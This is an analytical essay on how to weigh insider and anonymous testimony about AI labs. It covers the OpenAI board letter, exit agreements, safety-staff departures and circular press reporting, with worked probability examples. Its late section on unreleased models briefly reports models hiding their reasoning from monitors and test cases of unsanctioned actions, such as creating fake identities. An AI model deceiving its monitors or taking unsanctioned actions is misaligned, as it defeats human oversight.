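If 770 employees had each followed a signal that was right 70% of the time, about 230 would have refused to sign even if the board had made a mistake. Only 23 did not sign, so most employees were probably not relying on private judgement alone. A cascade is one possible explanation, but the published counts don't show who followed whom, since about 500 people had signed by the first count.

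People in the model see only each other's choices, while OpenAI's staff could talk to each other. Talking can prevent a cascade, because a doubter can pass on her reasons even if she ends up signing. It can also start everyone off with the same wrong information. According to The Mendocino Voice, former director Tasha McCauley testified that the board had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". This is second-hand, but if it is true, some signers got their information from Altman, and even the first two signers might not be independent sources.

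The model also assumes that each person gains only by being right, but the benefit of joining a threat to resign depends on how many others join. Even an employee who trusted the board would have had reason to sign if most of her colleagues were about to leave, since a company without staff would be worth little. She would be responding to the number of signatures without learning anything about Altman from it.

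Finally, the employees were judging more than one question. Many had good information about whether OpenAI would survive without Altman but knew hardly anything about what he had told the directors. Their signals about his honesty with the board would have been little better than chance, so 5.4 to 1 would be far too high for that question.

### Two letters by critics

Thirteen people signed "A Right to Warn" in June 2024, six of them anonymously. All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, as did two of the seven who had left. Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, signed by name.

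The signers stated few facts from their own experience. Besides complaining about confidentiality agreements, they wrote that some of them feared retaliation, but they described no particular incident. Most of the rest of the letter is demands, including an anonymous way to raise concerns with regulators and protection for staff who disclose confidential information after other channels have failed. Nanda said he had nothing to warn about at either DeepMind or his former employer, Anthropic, and signed because he supported the right to warn, so the thirteen signatures can't be counted as thirteen warnings.

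Each signer knew what their own agreement contained. But if OpenAI gave its staff a standard agreement, its eleven signers were all describing the same document, and a copy of it would be better evidence than all their signatures. Achiam, who later testified in Altman's favour, objected at the time that staff had always been free to voice worries about AI in public, as long as they kept company secrets. He was also speaking from experience, but an employee who mostly agrees with his company may never find out what he isn't allowed to say.

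In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees, all named, filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit opposing the plan to end the nonprofit's control of the company. They said that during their time there, OpenAI had used the nonprofit's control to attract recruits, and that Altman had stressed its importance at a staff meeting in late 2020. Anyone who attended could confirm or deny what he said, so the claim about the meeting is much easier to check than a general complaint about confidentiality. But a brief is a legal argument, not sworn testimony, and signers who were not at the meeting add no first-hand evidence about it.

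Four people signed both documents: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. The 25 signatures therefore came from at most 21 people, and could have come from as few as 15 if all six anonymous signers of the first document were also among the twelve who signed the brief. Rosie Campbell, who also signed the brief, testified at the 2026 trial that OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products while she worked there. A reader who treated her testimony as coming from someone other than the brief's twelve signers would count her twice.

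The signers risked different things. Current employees could have lost their jobs, which is presumably why they stayed anonymous. By June 2024 OpenAI had said it would not enforce its non-disparagement agreements, so former employees risked less of their equity than Kokotajlo had when he refused to sign one that spring. The twelve who signed the brief mainly risked their standing in a small industry where OpenAI is a major employer.

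### Why cost matters

A signature is more informative when the signer has something to lose, provided that the risk deters people who don't believe the letter more than people who do. Suppose a letter is free to sign, and 80% of those who believe it sign, along with 40% of those who don't, perhaps as a favour to friends. A signature then doubles the odds that the signer believes the letter. If signing could instead cost $1 million, and the rates fall to 20% and 1%, there will be far fewer signatures, but each will multiply those odds by 20.

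In November 2023, OpenAI employees had more to lose by refusing to sign the letter than by signing it. Suppose that an employee who trusted Altman had a 99% chance of signing, and that one who distrusted him had a 90% chance because of the money and the pressure. A reader who starts out 50% sure that an employee trusted Altman should raise that to only 52% if she signed, but lower it to 9% if she refused.

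After OpenAI fired him, Aschenbrenner turned down close to $1 million in equity because he would have had to sign a non-disparagement agreement to get it. His refusal is good evidence that he meant his criticism, though he could still have been mistaken.

Refusing to sign a letter does not necessarily mean disagreeing with its main demand. Aschenbrenner and Leike both refused to sign, though they largely agreed that the board should resign. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the board probably should have resigned because it had lost the employees' trust. He objected that the signers had not called for an independent board, although they had asked for two independent directors. Leike publicly called on the board to resign. Sutskever signed the letter even though he had accused Altman of lying.

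## Shared community, interests and silence

In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that April, said the company had lost nearly half of the people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work. Their number had fallen from about 30 to about 16. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes him as saying that the departures were not "a coordinated thing" and that people were "individually giving up".

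If he is right, the people who left had not worked out a story together, as people who draft a joint letter do. But they may still have had much the same training, friends, funders and beliefs about AI, and the same reason to speak or keep quiet.

### One community's view

Many AI safety researchers belong to a fairly small community. Researchers who presented their work at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, describe it as a single community that grew through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that outsiders need to understand its culture to evaluate its claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* adds that the community's members built their own intellectual ecosystem outside universities, and may have lost some of academia's strengths by doing so.

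Critics conclude that the warnings are one opinion repeated many times. Goldman reports the complaint that organisations with ties to effective altruism fund much of the work on AGI risk. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it takes the risk of human extinction from AI very seriously. According to The Free Press Journal's *Attempted Coup*, Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called the movement the ideological force behind AI safety in September 2026 and accused its followers of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.

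The objection has some force, leaving aside the accusation about motives. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone is more likely to take a job in AI safety. If ten such people later say that AI could kill everyone, they may be repeating what they believed before they joined a lab.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is reckless, and a 50% chance that the whole community is alarmist. If the community is not alarmist, each member would call a reckless lab reckless 80% of the time and a careful lab reckless 20% of the time. If the community is alarmist, each member would call any lab reckless 90% of the time. One member's statement then raises the probability that the lab is reckless to 61%. Statements from three members raise it to only 63%, and statements from five bring it back to 61%, because so much agreement suggests that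 the community is alarmist.

Now suppose the members say that the lab skipped a particular test, and each checked separately. Alarmists might believe this a little too readily, so assume they report it 85% of the time if it happened and 30% if it did not. The figures for the others stay at 80% and 20%. One account then raises the probability to 77%, and three raise it to 97%. The objection therefore weakens forecasts and general verdicts such as "reckless" the most, and weakens accounts of events that people witnessed much less.

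Jan Leike's complaints when he left OpenAI in May 2024 include both kinds of claim. Transformer quotes him as saying that his Superalignment team was "struggling for compute", or computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The remark about products depends heavily on Leike's outlook, since a colleague who worried less about AI might have thought the same budget generous. The shortage could be checked against OpenAI's allocation records, which would show how much computing power the team got. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, and Fortune (2024) mentions reports that it failed to provide this. The records might not settle whether OpenAI broke its word, because the promise covered four years, as NBC Los Angeles notes, and OpenAI disbanded the team after one.

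A shared background can also lead people to the same correct view. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, treat it as a weaker form of dependence than conferring, because people who went to the same school still differ in how well they use what they learned. When they asked 100 people to judge three economists who all predicted an unlikely stock market crash, trust in the first economist fell and recovered much as Bovens and Hartmann's model predicts. They then told participants that all three had studied at one school, described as either excellent or sloppy and out of date, because the effect of a shared education on the value of agreement depends on how good the education was. In AI safety, Sankar and the researchers disagree about how good the shared background is.

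An outlook that stayed the same also can't easily explain a change of mind. Kokotajlo was already worried about AGI in 2022, when he joined OpenAI because he thought he could help. He wrote that he left after "losing confidence" that the company would behave responsibly. Either OpenAI had changed, or he had learned more about it, or he had come to think that AGI was closer. The beliefs he already shared with the community may have shaped how he reacted.

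Members of the community also disagree about the labs. Kokotajlo had friends who stayed at OpenAI to work on AGI safety. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI* reports that Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman moved to Anthropic. Williams (2026) complains in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement has grown too close to AI companies, which is nearly the opposite of Sankar's complaint. Both complaints could be fair to different people, in which case knowing that someone is an effective altruist doesn't tell a reader much about what they will say about a particular lab.

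The objection applies equally to staff who defend their employer. Kokotajlo told Goldman that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. He wasn't surprised that each company concluded it would be good for humanity if that company reached AGI first. Ten engineers who say this about their own company also form a community with one outlook, and they are better paid than most such communities.

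### Who left OpenAI in 2024, and why

By mid-May 2024, Transformer had counted eight departures from OpenAI by people known for their concern about AI safety. The company reportedly fired two of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over an alleged leak. By August, Schulman and at least seven other researchers had also left.

Kokotajlo is a first-hand source only for his own reasons. He had left before most of the people he was counting, and he told Goldman he could not speak for all of them. He suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. So the interview gives one person's account of why he left and his guess about why the rest of the roughly 14 people did. His statement that nobody coordinated the departures has the same weakness, though friends still at the company may have told him how people were deciding.

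Some of the others did give reasons. Leike did so in public, and William Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote in a letter that August that they had resigned because they "lost trust" in how OpenAI would develop its systems. Ilya Sutskever's reasons are less clear. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* lists him among the researchers who walked away and attributes his exit to disagreements about how OpenAI handled safety research. Asked under oath why he had left, he said he had "a big new vision" that felt more suitable for a new company. That tactful answer doesn't rule out a disagreement, but a reader who wants to count him as a witness against OpenAI's safety work would need something he said about it.

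It is also hard to tell how unusual the departures were without knowing how many other people left. If a fifth of OpenAI's other researchers left during the same months, about six of the 30 would probably have left anyway.

Even if each person decided alone to leave, they may have been reacting to the same events. For Kokotajlo, the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 "sort of sealed the deal", because three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. Others on the safety staff watched this happen too. Kokotajlo said he had no access to what went on behind the scenes, so he might have misread what had happened on the board. If the others misread it too, they could have left separately and still all been wrong.

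### Interests on every side

People who share an interest are also likely to make the same errors. Ten employees who own shares in a lab all gain if the public trusts it, so they might praise it whether or not it deserves it. Agreement between people with opposed interests is stronger evidence, as when OpenAI's spokeswoman confirmed part of what Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had said about their dismissals.

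Almost everyone in these disputes has a stake in the outcome. The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to sell shares to the public within a year, which gives staff with equity a reason to avoid causing alarm. Safety researchers build their reputations on risks they want others to take seriously. People who dismiss those risks have stakes too. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) names OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as founders of a political fund that backs pro-AI candidates. It also names Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips most AI companies use, as a leading opponent of a slowdown.

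Todor Markov has several of these interests. He left OpenAI in 2024 and was a researcher at its rival Anthropic when he submitted a three-page declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The suit could have hurt OpenAI badly. Fortune (2025) quotes him as calling Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and how far he was involved in them. Markov's interests matter less if what Altman said is considered separately from what he knew. As an employee, Markov could know first-hand what Altman told the staff. But he could only infer what Altman really knew, and company documents would be better evidence of that than Markov's opinion, whoever employs him.

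Lawyers and historians give extra weight to testimony against interest, a statement that hurts the person who makes it, because people seldom invent things that harm them. Suppose an employee with a large stake in a lab would report a safety failure 30% of the time if it happened and 2% if it did not. Her report multiplies the odds that it happened by 15. A competitor might report the same failure 90% of the time if it happened and 45% if it did not, so the competitor's report would only double the odds.

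It can be hard to tell which interest a statement goes against. When Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever in October 2025, he said he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and that this interest had grown in value since he left. On his lawyer's instructions, he would not say how much it was worth. He also said OpenAI was probably paying for his lawyers, since he had received no bills and didn't know who else it would be. Companies often pay the legal costs of former executives, so this is not suspicious in itself. But when he confirmed he had wanted Altman fired, he was criticising the head of a company in which he owned a stake and which was probably paying for his lawyers.

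However, lawyers on both sides already had the 2023 memo in which Sutskever accused Altman of lying, so he could hardly deny making the accusation. Admitting that he had not checked what Mira Murati told him was bad for his reputation, but it helped OpenAI, and so perhaps his finances. He had also founded Safe Superintelligence, which works in the same field as OpenAI. Readers therefore can't assume that everything he said against Altman harmed his own interests, or that everything he said in OpenAI's favour was said for money.

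Motives are usually mixed in other industries as well. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020. At least 87% seemed to have moral reasons for speaking, at least 33% seemed to have a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Many had several motives at once, so a critic's resentment of his former employer is not evidence that he lacks a sincere concern. Beri and Baker inferred the motives from interviews and press reports. They tried to allow for whistleblowers making themselves look good, but for nine of the 30 they could not tell whether there was a grudge.

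### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May 2024, Vox reported that people who left OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. For many employees these shares made up most of their pay and could be worth millions of dollars, so former staff had a strong reason to say nothing critical. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed.

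The next day, Altman apologised on X. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he had not known about the provision, though he should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then published company documents. Kwon had signed a letter that gave a departing employee 60 days to sign or lose their shares. Altman had signed incorporation papers in April 2023 that gave the company wide powers to cancel shares or stop people from selling them. In two cases, the exit documents expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. One man who refused to sign and hired a lawyer received new documents under which he could not sell his shares in future sales arranged by the company. Altman could truthfully say that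 OpenAI had never taken anyone's shares, but the company could still make them worth much less by blocking their sale.

These papers are much better evidence of what Altman knew than any number of former employees' opinions. They still do not prove that he knew about the clauses, because executives sign long documents that they have not read closely. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the papers without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI did not answer directly.

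On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees in writing that it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not. It said it would remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and release former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described this as releasing most former employees.

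Readers could not immediately tell who was free to speak. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from around the end of May, estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the non-disparagement terms, and found only five who had publicly reported their release. It proposed that anyone not bound by the terms should say so, which would make the silence of the others more noticeable. But one former employee replied that OpenAI had released them from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on mentioning it, and that they had to ask the company for permission before telling anyone. Other people who were free to criticise OpenAI might therefore not have said so.

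Before May 2024, the silence of hundreds of former employees was almost no evidence that they were satisfied. Afterwards it was only somewhat better evidence. Another former employee who had signed wrote that the threat of financial penalties had never affected their decisions. This person thought researchers stayed quiet more because of confidentiality agreements, labs' informal power to make life harder for critics or their colleagues, and a wish to be neutral experts. OpenAI's policy change removed none of these. *A Right to Warn* came out less than two weeks later, and its signers were still complaining about confidentiality.

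### Counting people who stay silent

Five people at a lab with 1,000 staff might publicly say that it has become careless. How much the silence of the other 995 counts against that claim depends on how many of them would have spoken if they agreed.

Suppose that 1% of the staff would object if the claim were true, and 0.3% would object even if it were false. A reader should then expect ten objectors if it is true and three if it is false. When many people each have a small, separate chance of doing something, the number who do it roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected number is λ, the chance that exactly k people do it is

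λᵏ × e^(−λ) / k!

A reader would expect ten objectors at a careless lab and three at a careful one. The chance of exactly five is 3.8% at the careless lab and 10.1% at the careful one. The likelihood ratio is 3.8 divided by 10.1, or 0.38, so the five objectors count against the claim.

Suppose that only one would-be objector in five dares to speak. The expected number who speak falls to 2 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. The chance of five objectors is then 3.6% if the claim is true and 0.036% if it is false, so hearing from the same five people is about 100 times as likely if the claim is true.

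| People who object in public | Likelihood ratio if all objectors dare to speak | If half dare | If one in five dares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 12 | 101 |
| 10 | 154 | 5,100 | 42,000 |

In every column, each additional objector multiplies the odds by 10/3. The columns differ in how much everyone else's silence counts against the claim. Complete silence is evidence that the lab is not careless, at more than 1,000 to 1 if all objectors dare to speak, but just 4 to 1 if only one in five does.

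A reader who doesn't know how frightened the staff are can't use the 100 to 1 ratio. Suppose it is equally likely that everyone dares to speak and that only one in five does. The chance of five objectors is then about 3.7% if the claim is true and 5.1% if it is false, a ratio of 0.73. The five objectors again count slightly against the claim, because that number would not be unusual at a careful lab where people speak freely. Drawing a strong conclusion from the number of critics requires separate evidence of fear, such as OpenAI's exit papers.

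The calculation also assumes that staff are equally afraid whether or not the claim is true. If one in five dares to speak at a careless lab but everyone dares at a careful one, a reader should expect two objectors if the claim is true and three if it is false. Five objectors would then give a ratio of 0.36. But learning that the staff were afraid would then itself be evidence that the lab was careless.

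Beri and Baker's study covers only people who spoke out, so it doesn't measure how many people dare to speak. Of its 30 whistleblowers, at least 43% had to overcome a fear of retaliation, and 57% to 67% faced retaliation from their employers. Half first raised the matter inside their organisation, which suggests that public criticism is often not the first sign of a problem.

Only four of the 30, or 13%, sought anonymity, but this is weak evidence that anonymous insiders are rare. Beri and Baker drew their cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers whose reports had succeeded, and a case is less likely to become famous if nobody knows who the whistleblower was. They think this probably explains much of the low figure. The sample is also small. Even if it had been drawn at random from all whistleblowers, four in 30 would be compatible with a true share of about 4% to 31%.

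### When one speaker prompts others

The Poisson calculation works only if people decide independently, but they plainly did not after Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that "Jacob took the group chat public". Another wrote that it was what they had all been saying. The Irish Times reported that some workers at AI companies then began urging executives to pause development.

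The ratio of 100 to 1 can fall below 1 if one person at the lab of 1,000 dares to speak and four others speak because she has. Her example may give courage to everyone who already agreed with her. The five are then all the objectors there are, and the ratio is back to 0.38. Or the four may be friends who would have supported her whether or not she was right. If everyone who dares to speak brings four such friends, five speakers provide only as much information as one, and the ratio for one speaker in the table is 0.8.

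The messages about Coxon fit the first explanation better, because the employees said they already held these opinions. But they had also conferred, since they had formed or at least discussed the opinions in the same chat. Dates can help distinguish the two explanations. Josh Engels, who had worked on AGI safety at Google DeepMind, announced his departure after Coxon's post but said he had left three weeks earlier, according to The Free Press Journal. That puts his decision before the post, though Coxon may still have influenced when he announced it and what he wrote. His DeepMind colleague Bilal Chughtai resigned the week after the post, so Coxon could also have influenced his decision to leave.

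### Four exits in one week

Departures that happen close together can seem to share a cause even when they don't. In one week of February 2026, at least four well-known people announced that they were leaving Anthropic, OpenAI or Musk's xAI. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* acknowledged that their reasons varied, but concluded that key people responsible for keeping AI safe were leaving over ethical concerns.

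The reasons for leaving varied. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a two-page letter about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, and planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected in *The New York Times* to advertising in ChatGPT. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two of xAI's founders, posted friendly farewells, and Musk implied that he had pushed them out. Neither farewell, as Tech Brew describes them, mentions an ethical concern, so the common explanation of ethical concern fits at most two of the four departures.

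Weeks like this also happen by chance. Suppose that on average one prominent person a week publicly leaves one of the three companies, each for their own reasons. The chance of four or more exits in a given week is about 2%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is 63%. If the average is one exit every two weeks, the yearly chance is still 9%. Journalists are also more likely to write about a week with four exits than a week with none.

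News coverage can also make a cluster look bigger. Tech Brew's article includes OpenAI's dismissal of the safety executive Ryan Beiermeister, which the press reported that week but had happened in early January.

Sharma wrote that he had constantly felt pressure to set aside what matters most, and Hitzig wrote that OpenAI was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules. Both accounts bear on the broad claim that commercial pressure weakens a lab's principles. They count as two separate accounts, even though the resignations came close together, because Sharma and Hitzig worked for different companies and described different things.

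## Anonymous sources and repeated press reports

If two newspapers each quote "a person familiar with the matter", readers can't tell whether both spoke to the same person. Sharma and Hitzig gave their names, so readers can count them as two people.

### From one insider to ten articles

Suppose an engineer tells a reporter that her lab has closed a safety team. The reporter's outlet publishes the story, and eight others rewrite it without speaking to anyone at the lab. A tenth outlet's reporter gets confirmation from an unnamed employee. The ten articles are then based on the accounts of at most two employees. If the unnamed employee is the same engineer, or a colleague relying on the first article, they are based on only one. This is circular reporting, in which a claim seems to gain support from reports that all go back to the same source.

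Two outlets that report the same confidential decision may well share a source, because few people know about such a decision and fewer will discuss it. Suppose four people know and would talk, and each outlet interviews two of them, chosen at random. Only one of the six pairs the second outlet could interview avoids both of the first outlet's sources, so the chance that the outlets share no source is one in six. The real chance is probably lower, since a person who has talked to one reporter is more likely than others to talk to another.

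### What a two-source rule can show

The Associated Press's published standards allow material from anonymous sources only if it is information rather than opinion or speculation, reporters can't get it any other way, and the source is reliable and in a position to know it directly. The agency normally requires more than one such source, with rare exceptions when an authoritative person gives very detailed information.

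A second source protects against a first one who is lying or confused. But two employees who heard the same executive at the same meeting, or read the same memo, would satisfy the two-source rule. Willison (2023), in *Deciphering clues in a news article to understand how it was reported*, writes that the sources should ideally be people who "don't know each other". Few colleagues at an AI lab could meet that standard. The reporter, and usually the editor, know who the sources are and can ask how they learned what they say, but readers get only a short description of them.

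Willison uses a *New York Times* article about the 2023 feud on OpenAI's board to show how much descriptions of anonymous sources can reveal. The reporters cited an email they had viewed, which is a document. "Three people who were on the call" were first-hand witnesses. People "familiar with the exchange" had probably heard about it from someone who took part. The reporters also cited the same two people "familiar with the board's deliberations" for more than one claim, so adding up the attributions would count those two people more than once.

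A named source may also confirm less than they seem to. Three unnamed people told the *Times* that the researchers who later founded Anthropic had first tried to push Altman out of OpenAI. An Anthropic spokeswoman said only that the founders had negotiated their exit on agreeable terms, which Willison treats as partial confirmation. The claim that they tried to remove Altman still depended on the three unnamed people.

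### The Preparedness team

In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models could cause catastrophes. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*, Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) all credited the *Financial Times* for the news, so they add nothing to the original report as evidence that the team had closed.

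The rewrites also introduced differences. Engadget referred to "staff cuts", while TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. TNW also wrote that Jan Leike had told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products. He had said much the same when he resigned in 2024. If it is the same remark, TNW presented an old complaint as new testimony about a reorganisation two years after he left.

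The attribution then disappeared in *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents hosted by the OECD. Its summary states the closure as fact. The site warns that its information does not represent the OECD's official views, but a reader could easily mistake the entry for separate confirmation.

OpenAI denied the story. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) and TNW's amended article all quote the same statement from a spokesperson, so they contain one denial, just as the earlier articles contained one allegation. In it, the company said the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

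Engadget reversed its headline, apologised for "inaccurate information" and wrote that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW left its article unchanged but added a note above it saying that OpenAI disputed the article and that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report. TNW also wrote that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

TNW handled the dispute better, because a company's denial is only one side's account, and this denial contradicts less of the original report than it seems to. Both sides agree that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risks. They disagree about whether those people still form a Preparedness team, which depends partly on what counts as a team. Lists of the team's members and managers before and after July would show what changed.

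A second article can add evidence if its writer asks someone who knows. In February 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded a different group, its mission alignment team. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) then reported OpenAI's confirmation that it had moved the team's members to other roles. OpenAI knew this first-hand and had no obvious reason to confirm an awkward story if it were false.

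### A hundred interviews

In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz into whether Altman could be trusted. They interviewed more than 100 people with first-hand knowledge of how he does business. They also read Ilya Sutskever's 2023 memos and private notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 and now runs Anthropic.

No single claim in the investigation has close to 100 witnesses. For example, the reporters cite four people who worked on or closely with OpenAI's Superalignment team and who say it got 1% to 2% of computing power, not the 20% OpenAI had promised. OpenAI disputes this. If all four saw the figure in the same internal record, they are closer to one source than to four. Likewise, many of the people who talked about Altman's removal may have been repeating what Sutskever or Mira Murati had told them.

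Interviewing more people also makes it easier to find critics. Suppose 5% of the people who have worked with an honest executive would call him a liar because of a misunderstanding or a grudge. A hundred interviews would produce about five accusers. A reader therefore needs to know how many people said the opposite. Farrow and Marantz quote some of Altman's defenders and report that most of the people they spoke to shared Sutskever's and Amodei's low opinion of him. That proportion is more informative than a list of accusers, though it depends on whom the reporters approached and who agreed to talk.

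The interviews add most where they reached people unconnected to the memos. Sutskever had only Murati's word that Y Combinator pushed Altman out. The *New Yorker* reporters spoke to several of Y Combinator's founders and partners and saw material from the time, which indicated that the parting was not entirely mutual. Altman says Y Combinator never fired him, and its co-founder Paul Graham has said publicly that he only wanted Altman to choose between the two organisations. The claim is still disputed, but it no longer depends on Murati's account. Amodei's notes also describe his own dealings with Altman, years before Sutskever wrote the memos.

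One document can be stronger evidence than many further interviews. The reporters quote a message about GPT-4 Turbo in which Jason Kwon told Murati he was confused about where Altman had got the idea that the model needed no safety approval. The message is better evidence of Kwon's opinion than accounts from ten more people who had heard the story from Murati, but it doesn't show what Altman had said to her.

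Farrow and Marantz also found a case in which agreement among many people was almost worthless as evidence. Several people at rival companies and investment firms had repeated the same damaging rumour about Altman, but the reporters found no evidence for it after months of work and dozens of interviews.

Some of these distinctions disappeared when others summarised the investigation. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quoted the reporters' description of the documents as an "accumulation of alleged deceptions", but omitted their caveat that there was no smoking gun. Semafor also wrote that some directors saw the documents as proof that Altman could not be trusted. In the original, the directors took the memos as confirming what they already believed, so their reaction is weaker evidence of how convincing the memos were.

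### A hundred reports from one man

Before the 2003 Iraq war, American intelligence agencies received about 100 reports from a single informant, an Iraqi engineer in Germany codenamed Curveball. He said Iraq had built mobile factories for biological weapons. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed on what he said, but American analysts had almost no opportunity to question him themselves. In March 2005, the presidential commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction concluded that he had invented his story and that nearly all the intelligence on the mobile factories came from him.

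Other informants had seemed to support him. One had links to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The Defense Intelligence Agency decided in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but his claims still appeared in the official intelligence estimate that October. Another informant withdrew his story after the war.

The commission reported no evidence that the exile group had told Curveball what to say, so the two men may have lied separately. Their agreement still wasn't evidence for the story, since fabricators would have told it whether or not it was true. A newsroom that confirms a story with a second source therefore has to check how that source knows it, as well as whether the two sources have spoken to each other.

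### What "many employees" means

On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, some of them outside the two companies.

Two dozen is a lot of sources for a news story but a small share of the staff. If the two companies had 8,000 employees between them, 24 people would be 0.3%. The sources were also describing what their colleagues thought. Suppose all 24 were employees who had doubts, and each knew ten other colleagues who agreed. If those colleagues were all different people, 264 employees would have doubts, or 3.3% of the staff. If all 24 meant the same ten, the total would be 34. "Many" could also mean most of the researchers who work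 with the strongest models, which would be far more worrying than 3% of everyone. An anonymous staff survey could show which of these is true.

The sources' knowledge also varies by claim. Employees know first-hand about their own doubts and their fear that executives will put profit before safety. People who ran the internal tests could have seen models hide their reasoning or give monitors a misleading version of it. Someone outside the companies might know only what friends had said about those tests. Mills attributes the claims about the tests to "sources" in general, so a reader can't tell how many had seen the behaviour themselves. The one researcher she quotes at length was predicting that models smarter than people would be able to trick them.

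Other evidence supports parts of the report. Anthropic told Axios in August that it had an unreleased model, "Model 2", and no plans to release it (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). That confirms that a stronger internal model exists. But Anthropic described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it had never intended to release, and did not say it was too dangerous.

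OpenAI came closer to confirming the fear itself. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman as writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". The company was slowing the release of its Astra model, which posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. His remark and the delay are better evidence that OpenAI had a safety problem than another unnamed employee's account would be, since a delay costs the company money. However, they concern one model in August, not whatever OpenAI was testing in November.

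Evidence that models can be hard to contain also comes from outside the companies. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. The institute's findings did not depend on what employees told Axios.

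The same August article quotes an unnamed source who described "a lot of real concern" among researchers inside the labs. That person may be one of the two dozen whom Mills cited in November. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* also mentions the commentator Andrew Curran, who wrote that people he knew at the labs had begun to change their minds in June. His contacts could be different people from the ones Mills cited, but nothing in his remark shows this.

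Neither company denied the report. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Both answers fit the claim that the companies are struggling with safety, but neither is evidence of how many employees have doubts. OpenAI had flatly denied the Preparedness story, so its failure to deny this one supports the report, but only slightly, because a company can more easily deny closing a team than deny that many of its staff are worried.

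The described number of worried people changed as others repeated the story. In Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, "many employees" became "some employees". TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) ended with the claim that "industry leaders are seriously concerned". According to IBTimes UK, Senator Brian Schatz thought the alarm was nearly universal. None of these versions included a new count of employees. Even the headline on Mills's article described the models as "too powerful to ever release", which went further than her finding that many staff thought nobody could release them safely.

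### Questions to ask of an anonymous story

A reader can't interview the sources, but a few questions help to show how many there are and what they know.

- Who reported the claim first, and what has this outlet found out for itself? A link or a phrase such as "according to the *Financial Times*" often answers this.
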